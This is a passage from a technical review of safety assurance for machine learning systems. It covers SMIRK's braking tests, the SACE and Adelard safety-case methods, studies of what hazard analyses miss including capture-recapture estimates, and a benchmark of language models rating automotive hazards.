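The paper does not give the miss rate for the construction worker within 50 metres, but its totals allow an estimate. He appears in roughly a third of the 92,000 or so images at that range, so the component missed him in about 8% of those. That is above the 7% limit, though the average for all three figures is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the hardest group, but not for the construction worker. Because SMIRK never reconsiders an object it has rejected, rejecting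 him in a single frame before braking starts could mean that it doesn't brake for him at all. This did not happen in the four system tests that included him.

For the system tests, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two:

- a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, with the car travelling at 11 m/s, which had slowed to about 3 m/s when it hit;
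- a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, running towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit at 15.99 m/s.

In the second test, the gap closed in about a second, and the car lost almost no speed. The log shows no delay between the radar's first report of an imminent collision and the start of emergency braking, so the time must have been lost either before that report or after the brake command, in both cases outside the machine learning component. The paper does not identify the cause. SMIRK passed by the team's criterion, which required it only to start braking.

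The other 13 scenarios tested ghost braking with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. SMIRK did not brake for any of these shapes, including in repeats with small random changes. But the simulator contains only the objects that somebody adds, so the team could not test SMIRK against the variety of objects beside a real road. Borg and colleagues list this among their main lessons and say that how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data remains an open question. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical one, and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

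### What an assessor of the whole car would still ask

Somebody who had to approve a car with SMIRK in it would need answers that a component safety case cannot give:

- **How does SMIRK work with other driver assistance?** The design assumes that the car has other systems for large animals, lane keeping and other kinds of collision, and that they share sensors and brakes with SMIRK. Borg and colleagues leave their interaction to future work. If another system steers around a pedestrian while SMIRK brakes at full power, something has to decide which takes priority.
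- **Does the driver know when to take over?** When the safety cage rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. But it has no driver interface, so the driver doesn't learn that it has rejected anything.
- **What happens to someone sitting or lying in the road?** The team did not design SMIRK for them. The paper's summary of the operating domain doesn't mention posture, so it does not clearly exclude a person who has fallen.
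- **How does the car detect that it has left the operating domain?** An early version of the anomaly detector examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog. It could not reliably reject the simple shapes, so the team switched to the area around the detected object.
- **What protects against ghost braking at close range?** The anomaly detector was unreliable for objects less than 10 metres away, so the team switched it off at those distances.

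Some of these questions may lead to new hazards, and others to requirements for the radar, the brakes or the driver's display.

### Later work

Borg and colleagues hoped that others would extend SMIRK's operating domain and update the safety case to match. Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) extended the data in *PCICF*. They judged that the original images did not represent city junctions well enough, because only one pedestrian ever crosses at a time. Their new data set, MoreSMIRK, has 104 crossing patterns, with up to three people coming from each side. They use it to recognise and describe crossings in real video, but do not revise SMIRK's hazard analysis or safety case.

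Their criticism shows how much would change in a larger operating domain, not that the original safety case was wrong, since SMIRK was never meant for city junctions. For example, the team justified the rule that a rejected object stays rejected on the grounds that each scenario contains only one object. With six people crossing, SMIRK would have to track which of them it had rejected, and confusing one with another could stop it from braking for someone it had not rejected. A new hazard analysis would have to consider this risk before anyone set new requirements for the detector.

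The research programme's next project builds on SMIRK's results but deals with transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces, according to Halmstad University's *SMILE IV*.

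## How the wider safety case supports the assumption: SACE and an office robot

The SMIRK project relied on a wider safety case to support its scoping assumption, but nobody wrote one. SACE is the University of York's method for writing such a case for autonomous systems, which make decisions without direct human control. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* divides the work into eight stages, from describing where the system will operate to verifying that it meets its requirements (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). Version 1.1, published in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage, so the parts relevant to the scoping assumption have changed little since 2022.

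The argument starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The team then argues that the system is safe inside its operating domain and stays safe if it leaves. The argument for safety inside the domain depends on a list of hazardous scenarios. If the list is incomplete, the team can control every scenario on it and still have a dangerous system.

A small black square on the diagram marks the link to the list of hazards. It is an assurance claim point, where the team must supply a confidence argument. Similar squares mark the description of the operating domain, the safety requirements and the design. A reader who doubts the requirements in an AMLAS case finds an assumption, A1.1, but in a SACE case they can check a separate argument and the documents behind it. Because the confidence argument covers whether the list of hazards is right, the main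 argument can focus on whether the hazards are under control, which keeps it readable.

### An object in the robot's path

Many of the examples in SACE feature a robot that delivers small packages around an office. In stage 1, the team describes the office and what the robot does on its own. The robot can't load or unload packages, for instance, so a person has to. The description needs the right amount of detail. Hawkins and colleagues call "walls" too vague because some sensors, such as laser scanners, can't detect a translucent wall, so the team has to record what the walls and doors are made of.

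The team also lists operating scenarios, such as the robot following a planned path or the robot and a person approaching the same corner from different corridors. In stage 2, the analysts break each scenario into steps. At some steps, the robot needs the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead. At others, called decision points, it has to choose what to do.

Suppose the robot is following its path and there may be an object in the way. It can continue at the same speed, continue more slowly, change path, or stop and wait. The analysts combine each option with the real state of the corridor and with what the robot believes about it, then write down the outcome. The published extract has nine rows, including these:

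- There is an object, the robot knows it, and it continues at the same speed. This is hazardous, because they collide.
- There is an object, the robot knows it, and it continues more slowly. They still collide, but less severely.
- There is an object, the robot knows it, and it changes path. This is safe.
- There is an object, the robot knows it, and it stops and waits. The robot may be an obstruction.
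- There is an object, the robot is unaware of it, and it continues at the same speed. They collide.
- There is no object, the robot believes there is none, and it continues at the same speed. This is safe.

In the first two rows, the robot detects the object correctly but still hits it. A team that looked only for detector errors would miss both cases.

A full table would have 16 rows, one for each combination of two real states, two beliefs and four options. The extract leaves out every case in which the robot believes an object is present when it isn't. Hawkins and colleagues cover this error with a different example, in which a car at a roundabout stops for a nonexistent cyclist and risks being hit from behind.

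The table also has room for only one object. Changing path is safe if the new path is clear, but a robot that swerves around a box could hit somebody walking beside it. The analysts will find this hazard only if they add that person to the scenario.

They can then consider how bad each outcome would be. According to Hawkins and colleagues, a collision might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and a wet floor could make the collision worse because the robot brakes less well.

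Finally, the analysts write each hazardous scenario in a standard form that states what the robot is doing, the state of the environment and the robot's decision. In one scenario, in effect, the robot is following a planned path, there is a static object in the path, and the robot maintains its speed and direction. The analysts deliberately leave out the robot's belief, because a false belief is a possible cause of the scenario and not part of it. The scenario therefore has at least two possible causes, a missed detection and a bad decision, so the team will later have to set requirements for both the detector and the decision software.

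### The claim that the list is complete

The confidence argument for the list consists of five claims:

- **G2.1:** the team has identified all hazardous scenarios associated with the system's operation.
- **G2.2:** the team has sufficiently identified potentially hazardous situations.
- **G2.3:** validation of the list gives confidence that it is adequate.
- **G2.4:** the team has correctly analysed the decisions relevant to all operating scenarios.
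- **G2.5:** the analysis has adequately considered how the system interacts with its environment.

G2.2 and G2.3 support G2.1, and G2.4 and G2.5 support G2.2. The evidence for both G2.4 and G2.5 is the decision analysis report, which contains tables like those for the office robot. G2.3 has separate evidence, a validation report, which may describe a review by a suitably qualified person who did not do the analysis, or further analysis such as simulation.

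G2.4 covers only the operating scenarios that the team listed in stage 1. If nobody thought of people running through the corridors during a fire alarm, the analysts could still complete a perfect table for every listed scenario, and G2.4 would be true. G1.4, a separate claim in stage 1, is that the operating scenarios are complete and correct. Anyone checking the list of hazards therefore also has to check the list of operating scenarios.

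G2.1 is worded more strongly in the diagram than in the text beneath it. The diagram includes the word "all", but the text requires the team to show that it has "sufficiently" identified the scenarios. For A1.1, the diagram was weaker than the text because it omitted the word "correctly".

### From the list to the detector's requirements

In stage 3, the team writes a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to be sufficiently safe. It consists mainly of safety requirements for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep far enough from the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle brakes suddenly. This requirement covers what the car does, and the team later works out what the brakes must do to meet it.

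The concept may also include a reduced operating domain for when something goes wrong. For example, if a passenger shuttle's long-range sensors fail, the shuttle may continue only at low speed. For every hazardous scenario on the list, the team has to argue that a system following the concept would reduce the risk enough.

In stage 4, the team passes the requirements down through the design. Suppose the system requirement is that the office robot must stop before reaching any object in its path. Suppose also that the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 m/s². It then needs about 1.9 metres to stop, so the team requires the detector to report any object in the path while it is still at least 2 metres away.

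If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 3 metres to stop. If it detects somebody at 2 metres, it will still be moving at 1 metre a second when it reaches them. A team that considered wet floors when it assessed injuries, but not when it calculated the stopping distance, would set the wrong requirement even though it had identified the hazard.

The team repeats the stage 4 argument at every level of the design. In one car example from Hawkins and colleagues, the levels run from the whole vehicle down to its control system, perception and then detection. At each level, the team claims in G4.1 that it has adequately "allocated, decomposed and interpreted" the requirements from the level above. It makes a separate claim for each requirement, so it is hard to lose one by accident. It also has to explain why the new requirements preserve the intent of the old one, not just link the two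 in a table.

At the level of the machine learning component, G4.1 is close to what A1.1 assumes. But G4.1 only concerns whether requirements match those one level up, so it can be true of requirements that accurately follow a mistaken safe operating concept. To replace the assumption with an argument, the team needs linked claims that the description of the operating domain is right, the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough, the safe operating concept controls those scenarios, and no errors were introduced at any level down to the component.

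### Where each mistake should come to light

The five ways in which A1.1 can be false correspond to different stages of SACE.

| Mistake | Stage that should catch it | What the team does there |
|---|---|---|
| The analysts missed a hazard | 2, and 6 for hazards that the design creates | Analyses decisions and interactions, then looks for ways the chosen design could fail |
| They underrated the risk | 3, with severity from 2 | Compares the risk of each scenario with the definition of "sufficiently safe" |
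| A requirement does not control its hazard | 3 for the whole system, 4 for its parts | Justifies each requirement against the scenario or the requirement it came from |
| A requirement went to the wrong part, or to none | 4 | Traces every requirement from the level above |
| The operating domain is wrong | 1, and 7 if the system leaves the domain | Validates the description and plans for what happens outside it |

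SACE helps least with underrated risks. Hawkins and colleagues say that analysts can assign a severity to each outcome, but give no method for estimating how often a scenario will occur. They also take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, though they acknowledge that it is hard to settle. The UK Law Commission asked the public whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. None of the three options won a majority. A team that uses SACE will still need a conventional risk assessment like the one ISO 26262 describes.

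In Stage 6, the team looks for hazards again, now that it knows which parts it will use. The analysts apply prompt words to each part. For a perception system, "less" could mean detecting fewer objects than are present, and "part of" could mean detecting only part of an object. Hawkins and colleagues propose extra prompts for autonomous systems, including "intermittent", which might have led the stop-sign team to ask about clustered misses. In the office example, the team uses the same analysis to find that the robot may not detect translucent walls, so they add a different type of sensor.

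In stage 7, the team considers how the system will recognise the edge of its operating domain, a problem that SMIRK's developers did not solve. For example, an agricultural robot that is safe in rain but not in snow may meet sleet. The edge that the system can detect may also differ from the documented one. In one example, a car with a rainfall limit treats its wipers switching to their fast setting as the edge, which is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit.

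### Joining the two safety cases

One safety case supports the claim that the detector meets its requirements, and the other supports the claim that those requirements are right. The two cases therefore rely on each other without being circular, but there could still be a gap between them.

The introduction to SACE contains such a gap. According to it, the method stops at requirements for subsystems and leaves those for individual components to other guidance, such as AMLAS. But AMLAS starts with the component's requirements already in place. If a team took both statements literally, nobody would have to justify the step from subsystem to component, which is where the office robot's 2 metres came from. Teams should follow the later description of stage 4, which closes the gap by continuing down to components and sending the team to AMLAS only once a machine learning component has its requirements.

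SACE also assumes that a conventional safety process runs alongside it to deal with hazards that have little to do with autonomy. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems (SASWG), divides the work in much the same way. It concentrates on autonomy and machine learning and leaves general safety engineering to existing standards. Avoiding duplicate guidance is sensible, but someone on each project has to check that there are no gaps between the autonomy work and the general safety work.

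The developers of the office robot's detector could cite the exact claim in the wider safety case that supports assumption A1.1, and the version of the requirements document they used, instead of only stating the assumption. The system team could cite the component safety case as evidence for each requirement it gave the detector, and cite any limits the developers reported. If either team changed its document, the other would know which claim to check again.

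Suppose the developers find that the detector picks up glass doors only within 1 metre. They have to tell the system team, because changing the component safety case can't fix the problem. The system team could add a sensor or lower the robot's speed to 1 metre a second, at which it can stop within 1 metre on a dry floor. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar situation with bought-in parts that cannot meet their original requirements. The team may change the design and redefine the requirements, as long as it can still trace the new requirements to the level above.

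### Two templates that argue for completeness

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London safety consultancy Adelard, also made the completeness of the hazard list an explicit claim in the argument templates they wrote for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They had in mind systems such as surveillance drones and driverless vehicles that carry equipment.

Their template for hazard analysis has six claims. Three are that the analysis uses suitable criteria for judging risk, an appropriate process and competent people. The other three are that it identifies all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls. Because only credible causes are required, analysts can leave out very unlikely ones if they justify doing so. SACE gives much more detail on how to analyse a decision, but none of its five claims about the hazard list covers the analysts' competence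 or the criteria for risk, so a team could usefully combine the two.

Bloomfield and colleagues apply a second template, for requirements, to both the whole system and a machine learning component. At each level, the team argues that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. For the component, completeness means that the team understands every way the component could contribute to a hazardous event, and can trace each to the training data, the limits on learning or some other function. The component safety case then contains an argument about completeness where AMLAS has an assumption. But that argument starts from the hazardous events found for the whole system, so it can't make up for any that were missed.

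The templates also allow for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. The team draws each defeater on the diagram and then looks for evidence to answer it. Adelard collected defeaters at two workshops in 2020. One is that identifying all hazardous events is impossible, and the suggested response is to use simulation to look for possible accident sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a response may only reduce a doubt, and that the team may have to change its claim.

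Confidence arguments could go on for ever, because the evidence for trusting a hazard list also has to be trustworthy. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". They suggest arguing once, in a separate part of the safety case, for any grounds for trust that apply throughout it, such as competent staff and good record-keeping.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build on the Adelard templates. They replace the claim that a system is acceptably safe with the claim that it satisfies all its safety requirements. This works only if satisfying the requirements would make the system safe, so they state that condition as a claim that needs its own support. This claim is the nearest equivalent to A1.1 in their argument. They refer readers to Adelard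 for most of the argument that the requirements are complete, and concentrate on deriving a numerical target for the component.

The main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. The analysts ask how information passed between the vehicle's parts could go wrong. If the object detector misclassifies something, the path planner receives a wrong value, and the vehicle may go too close to the equipment or hit it. A fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, connects the misclassification to the loss of a safe distance. The team decides how often it can tolerate that loss and works backwards to the highest misclassification rate it can allow.

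A hazard that the analysts missed has no fault tree, so it adds nothing to the calculated risk, and the omission makes the result look better. One of the vehicle's safety properties, "No collision", shows how an omission might happen. Dong and colleagues define it as avoiding all the obstacles the vehicle perceives. A vehicle that hit an obstacle it had never detected would satisfy the literal wording. The wording is probably loose, since the analysis does consider collisions caused by the detector, but a reviewer should question it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their argument are undeveloped, and warn that analysts may do the work badly if they lack experience or data.

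### Whether anyone can list every hazard

Most of the arguments against G2.1 come from people who write such methods. Hawkins and colleagues concede that a complex, open environment such as an urban street has too many operating scenarios for anyone to list. Some of the unlisted scenarios may be hazardous, and the team will have done nothing about them. The aim is to leave as few of these unlisted hazardous scenarios as possible.

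Even an office can have too many possible states to check one by one. If ten features matter, such as the lighting, the floor and the people nearby, and each has four possible states, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than eight years of full-time work, before considering the robot's beliefs and options. A coarser description would shorten the work but hide differences such as that between glass and plaster.

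Checking that the list of hazards is complete is harder, because analysts cannot inspect hazards they have missed. Bloomfield and colleagues say that absolute assurance of completeness is difficult except in trivial cases. They and the SACE team offer several partial remedies.

Independent review is the simplest check. A fresh reader may notice a missing decision or an entry carelessly marked "safe" in a table. But a reviewer who starts from the team's documents also starts with the team's assumptions about the office, and SMIRK's reviewers came from the same organisations as its analysts. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a broad range of expertise, including the people who will use the system. An evening cleaner, for example, would know when the floors are wet. They also note that suitable experts are hard to find. Experiments are needed to find out how much even good analysts miss.

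Simulation can cover far more combinations than a group of people in a meeting. It is good at finding dangerous interactions between things the team already knows about, such as a robot that swerves around a box and into a person, but it can't reveal hazards from things nobody has modelled, such as a catering trolley. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the tools may be unreliable, particularly if they were not designed for safety work.

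Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the list with scenarios that systems have recorded in operation, which depend less on the analysts' imagination. But SACE covers only the work before deployment, so the makers of a new kind of robot would have to use trials or data from similar machines. If unlisted scenarios occur at random at a steady rate, 1,000 hours of trials without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that they occur fewer than about three times per 1,000 hours. A hundred robots that each worked 2,000 hours a year could still meet up to about 600 unlisted scenarios a year. Most of these might be harmless, but the trials would not show which ones.

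Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a limited deployment to gain confidence in the system. This produces more relevant data, but it exposes people to hazards the team has not yet found, so the team has to justify that risk as well.

Resilience differs in accepting that the list will be incomplete. The team designs the system to behave safely in situations that nobody foresaw, for example by giving it different types of sensor that are unlikely to fail together. Two identical cameras would probably miss the same glass door. Resilience also requires a safe fallback action. For an office robot, the obvious choice is to stop, but the analysts' table lists "stop and wait" as a possible obstruction. If the robot stops in front of a fire exit, it creates a hazard that the team has to analyse like any other.

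These remedies can support a claim that the team has sufficiently identified the hazardous scenarios for a particular office and a particular use of the robot, but not a claim that it has identified all hazardous scenarios on a city street. The team should therefore write "sufficiently" in the diagram and state beside it which places and uses the evidence covers. The detector's developers may read no other part of the wider safety case, and they need to know how far they can rely on the claim.

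## Experiments on what hazard analyses miss

When researchers have no complete list of hazards to check a hazard analysis against, they usually measure how much it misses by having two people analyse the same system separately. Any credible hazard that only one of them finds is one the other missed. The comparison can't reveal hazards that both missed, but under certain assumptions researchers can use it to estimate how many there are.

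### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared failure mode analysis with STPA on a forward collision avoidance system. The system warns the driver of a likely crash and brakes if the driver does not respond. One author had analysed it with STPA for an earlier study. A second author then applied failure mode analysis, using the same documents but without looking at the STPA results. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had taken about the same time.

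The analyst using STPA found 22 hazards, and the analyst using failure mode analysis found 21. The combined list has 30, so each analyst missed more than a quarter of them. The STPA analyst missed eight, including an attacker who impersonates a sensor and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Even after the comparison, this analyst credited STPA with an "almost complete set of potential hazards", which suggests that an analyst's confidence is poor evidence that a list is complete.

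The omissions from the failure mode analysis matter more to a team with a machine learning component. They include wrong information from the object detection system and three kinds of unwanted braking after a false signal. SMIRK's ghost braking is also unwanted braking of this kind. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the paper elsewhere gives false brake activation as an example of a failure mode.

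The count of shared hazards is uncertain because matching the two lists takes judgement. The text gives 13 shared hazards and 9 that only STPA found, but the detailed comparison lists 11 that only STPA found. The counts differ because two STPA hazards each match two entries in the failure mode analysis. For example, STPA has one hazard for errors in the car's status and the collision probability, while the other analyst listed a wrong collision probability and a wrong object speed separately.

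The authors classed no hazard in either list as human error, and they suggest that the system involves little human input. But the driver receives the warning, and responding to it resets the system, so a driver who brakes too gently might cancel automatic braking that the car still needs. If that is a real hazard, two analysts using different methods both missed it.

The study also can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The failure mode analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, and the STPA analyst was a researcher with five. Sulaman and colleagues accept that two analysts given the same information are likely to reach different results, and they suggest repeating the comparison with teams of three or four. Giving each method to at least two teams would help, because if two teams using the same method differed as much as these two analysts did, the choice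 of method would explain little of the difference.

Finding a hazard does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The failure mode analyst scored each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores to rank the hazards. The failed switch to manual braking tied for the highest score, at 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The hazard involving the attacker scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, although its consequences could be just as severe. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is sometimes misleading.

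Other comparisons favour STPA more clearly. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply STPA, failure mode analysis and fault trees to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision avoidance system. STPA covered more software safety requirements but took inexperienced analysts longer. The experiment helps in choosing a method to teach, but it is weak evidence of how much an experienced team would miss. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) reports a similar trade-off between hazards found and time spent, and found weaknesses in every method it tested.

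Sulaman and colleagues also describe a study of a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the oceans, in which STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official analyses. But they caution that the people who developed STPA, or helped develop it, did the earlier comparisons of this kind.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture estimation comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second sample. The share of marked fish in the second sample indicates what share of all the fish the biologist marked. SMIRK's developers used the technique to estimate the number of problems in their documents, and the same calculation works for hazards.

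Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23. Team B found 12 of team A's 20 hazards, or 60%. If team B is just as good at finding the hazards that team A missed, its 15 hazards are 60% of the total, so the total is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*<sub>A</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> ÷ *m*,

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number they share. Here it suggests that two hazards are still missing.

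Suppose both teams took the same training course and learned to notice the same things. They still find 20 and 15 hazards, but 14 of them are the same. The estimate falls to 20 × 15 ÷ 14, or about 21, which matches the 21 hazards they found between them. Their work now appears complete, even though they found fewer hazards than before. If the system really has 25 hazards, they have missed four instead of two.

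The formula assumes that the teams' findings are independent, meaning team B is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not team A found it. Shared training breaks that assumption, and shared documents or a shared employer can too. The assumption can fail even for teams with nothing in common, because some hazards are easier to find than others.

In a hypothetical system with 28 hazards, 12 are so obvious that every team finds them. Each of two teams has a one-in-four chance of finding each of the other 16. On average, each team finds 12 + 4 = 16 hazards, and 12 + 1 = 13 of these are found by both. Together the teams find 19, and the estimated total is 16 × 16 ÷ 13, or just under 20. The estimate therefore implies that the teams missed about one hazard, when they actually missed nine.

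Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues on several programs written from the same specification. Two or more programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Prokop, a NASA engineer, concludes that a team that wants a truly different backup program should start from different requirements and verify it separately. A second hazard analysis that starts from the first team's description of the system has the same weakness as programs written from a shared specification.

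The estimate can also be too high, because methods that look for different things produce less overlap, which raises the total. For the collision avoidance system, the formula gives 22 × 21 ÷ 13, or about 36 hazards, if 13 of them match. Merging the failure mode entries that match the same STPA hazard leaves 19 entries and 11 matches, which gives 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38. The analysts had found 30, so six to eight would be missing. However, the shared documents lower the estimate, and nobody can tell whether this effect is larger than that of the different methods.

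Small samples add to the uncertainty. In the example with 20 and 15 hazards, one extra match lowers the estimate from 25 to 23. In Sulaman and colleagues' study, the second author added one match when reviewing the first author's comparison.

### Where past failures began

An incomplete analysis does harm only if what it left out leads to failures. Older studies of conventional control systems and software suggest this happens often.

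In HSE's *Out of control* (2003), Britain's workplace safety regulator examined incidents that involved control systems. The analysis itself dates from the first edition, in 1995. It covers 34 incidents, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes as follows:

| Primary cause | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
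| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

HSE considers the lessons still valid, but the incidents are not a random sample, because HSE used them to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. Even with a random sample of 34 incidents, the share attributed to specifications could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 60%. "Inadequate specification" also covers more than missed hazards, because a team can identify a hazard and still specify the wrong response to it.

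Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, including 87 safety-related errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's. Lutz traced each fault to the human mistake behind it, and then to weaknesses in how the teams worked. Functional faults, meaning faults in what the software did, occurred mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related functional faults, but in a smaller share of all 209 safety-related errors.

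Faults at the interfaces between components, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team. The scoping assumption, A1.1, concerns this kind of handover. Lutz's advice was to "modularize responsibility in a development project without modularizing communication", and to track hazards across team boundaries. All these errors were found before deployment, so the study shows how mistakes enter software but not how often they cause accidents.

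Prokop's own study covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace. In 22 of them (40%), the software lacked code that could have averted the problem, because a requirement was missing or nobody had anticipated the situation. The Mars Polar Lander is one. Prokop judged that in about nine of the 55 incidents (16%), nobody could reasonably have known about the problem in advance. By that judgement, people could have foreseen the problem in at least 13 of the 22 incidents with missing code. Prokop acknowledges that such judgements are subjective, and it is much easier to see what code was missing after an accident.

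These figures are shares of known failures or errors and don't count the systems that worked, so they don't give the chance that the hazard analysis for a machine learning system is wrong. HSE's 15 inadequate specifications, for example, could have come from a hundred control systems or a hundred thousand.

The categories don't transfer well to machine learning either. An investigator could usually tell whether a fault in an older program was in its specification or its code, but a lack of roadworks in a model's training data could count as either. A model can also fail on an ordinary image that its requirements clearly cover, without any identifiable mistake in its code. If such failures are common, missing requirements may account for a smaller share of failures than they did in Prokop's incidents, even if hazard analyses have not improved.

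### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model could provide a second analysis at little cost. Earlier studies, such as Qi and colleagues' 2025 case study of STPA with ChatGPT, mostly looked at particular systems or tools. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 3,000 hazard analysis cases that certified safety engineers had produced in real car projects, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them.

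In every case, a car produces drive force when it should not. The cases differ in the speeds, the road, the weather and the other people nearby. Each model received three worked examples along with the case. It had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk, and then rate severity, exposure and controllability. The ISO 26262 table converts those three ratings into the overall rating.

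The models scored close to the maximum of 1 for naming the people at risk, but no higher than 0.200 for describing how the malfunction would lead to harm in the particular situation. Another language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed closely with those of safety engineers on a sample of 180. Wu and colleagues found that the descriptions often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In their printed example, the experts mention a downhill road and the model does not, but the scenario as printed doesn't mention the slope either, so the model may not have been given this detail.

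GPT-5.5 achieved the best macro-F1 score for the overall rating, 0.261 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision and recall for one rating, and macro-F1 averages it over all the ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A few simple rules that used no language model scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability alone, the rules scored higher than 13 of the 18.

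In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h and someone is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated the case E4, S3 and C1, which add up to 8 and give integrity level B. The model gave the same exposure and severity classes but rated controllability C3, and this one difference raises the sum to 10 and the level to D. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model focused on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the driver's chance to avoid it.

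That mistake would cost money, but rating a hazard too low can remove a safety requirement. With only the examples, the models gave the lowest rating, quality management, to 14.9% of the cases that the experts had rated A, B or C. The figure rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning first. Among cases the experts had rated C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

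Overall accuracy can hide a model's tendency to underrate serious hazards. Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, the best result of any model. But quality management is so common among the correct answers that a model can gain accuracy by choosing it more often. A team that picked its model by accuracy alone might therefore pick one with this tendency.

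Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what a team could get today. The experts' ratings are also open to dispute. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions, and a third settled the rest. But they were reviewing existing work, which is easier to agree on than ratings made from scratch.

Wu and colleagues conclude that current models suit hazard exploration and documentation better than risk assessment. Their evidence on risk assessment is good for this one malfunction, but they did not test the kind of exploration that matters for A1.1, which is finding hazards that the engineers missed. Each case already names the failure and the hazard for the vehicle.

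### Using a second analysis as a check

The case for a second analysis is strong. On the collision avoidance system, STPA found 22 hazards and failure mode analysis added eight more. Both the method and the analyst had changed, so the result doesn't show which change accounts for the extra findings. A team that can do only one extra analysis should therefore change both. It should also choose people with a different background and have them write their own description of the system before they see the first team's.

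Disagreement between the lists is more informative than agreement, because each credible new hazard shows that the first list was incomplete, while identical lists may only mean that the analysts think alike. Likewise, a capture-recapture estimate well above the number of hazards found gives the team a reason to keep looking, but an estimate close to that number is not a reason to stop.

In a SACE case, the results would go into the validation report for claim G2.3. Readers could judge them only if the report stated what information the second team had, how the two lists were matched and which hazards were new. The new hazards may also point to a weakness in the first analysis. If most of them involve people, for example, the first team should recheck every step where a person and the system interact.

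A language model can reasonably suggest hazards for engineers to check, as long as the engineers make their own list first and do not let the model remove anything from it. They should also rate the risks themselves. A model is not fully independent of the team, because it has probably learned from many of the same standards and textbooks, and it becomes less independent if the team gives it their own analysis.

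A better experiment would use past hazard analyses that missed a hazard later found in service. Researchers would give a model the original analysis, then count how often it suggested the missing hazard and how many useless suggestions engineers had to read to find it. They would have to choose hazards that became public after the model was trained, because it might otherwise reproduce them from accident reports in its training data.

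## Sepsis treatment software: hazard analysis split between maker and hospital

Hospital software in England needs two hazard analyses because two organisations are responsible for its safety. The maker analyses the product, and the hospital analyses what could go wrong when its staff use it. The AI Clinician, an experimental program from Imperial College London, shows why the maker can't do both analyses. It recommends drug doses for people with sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail.

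### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Sepsis can lower blood pressure enough to damage the organs. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either is harmful, and doctors disagree about the right dose for a particular patient.

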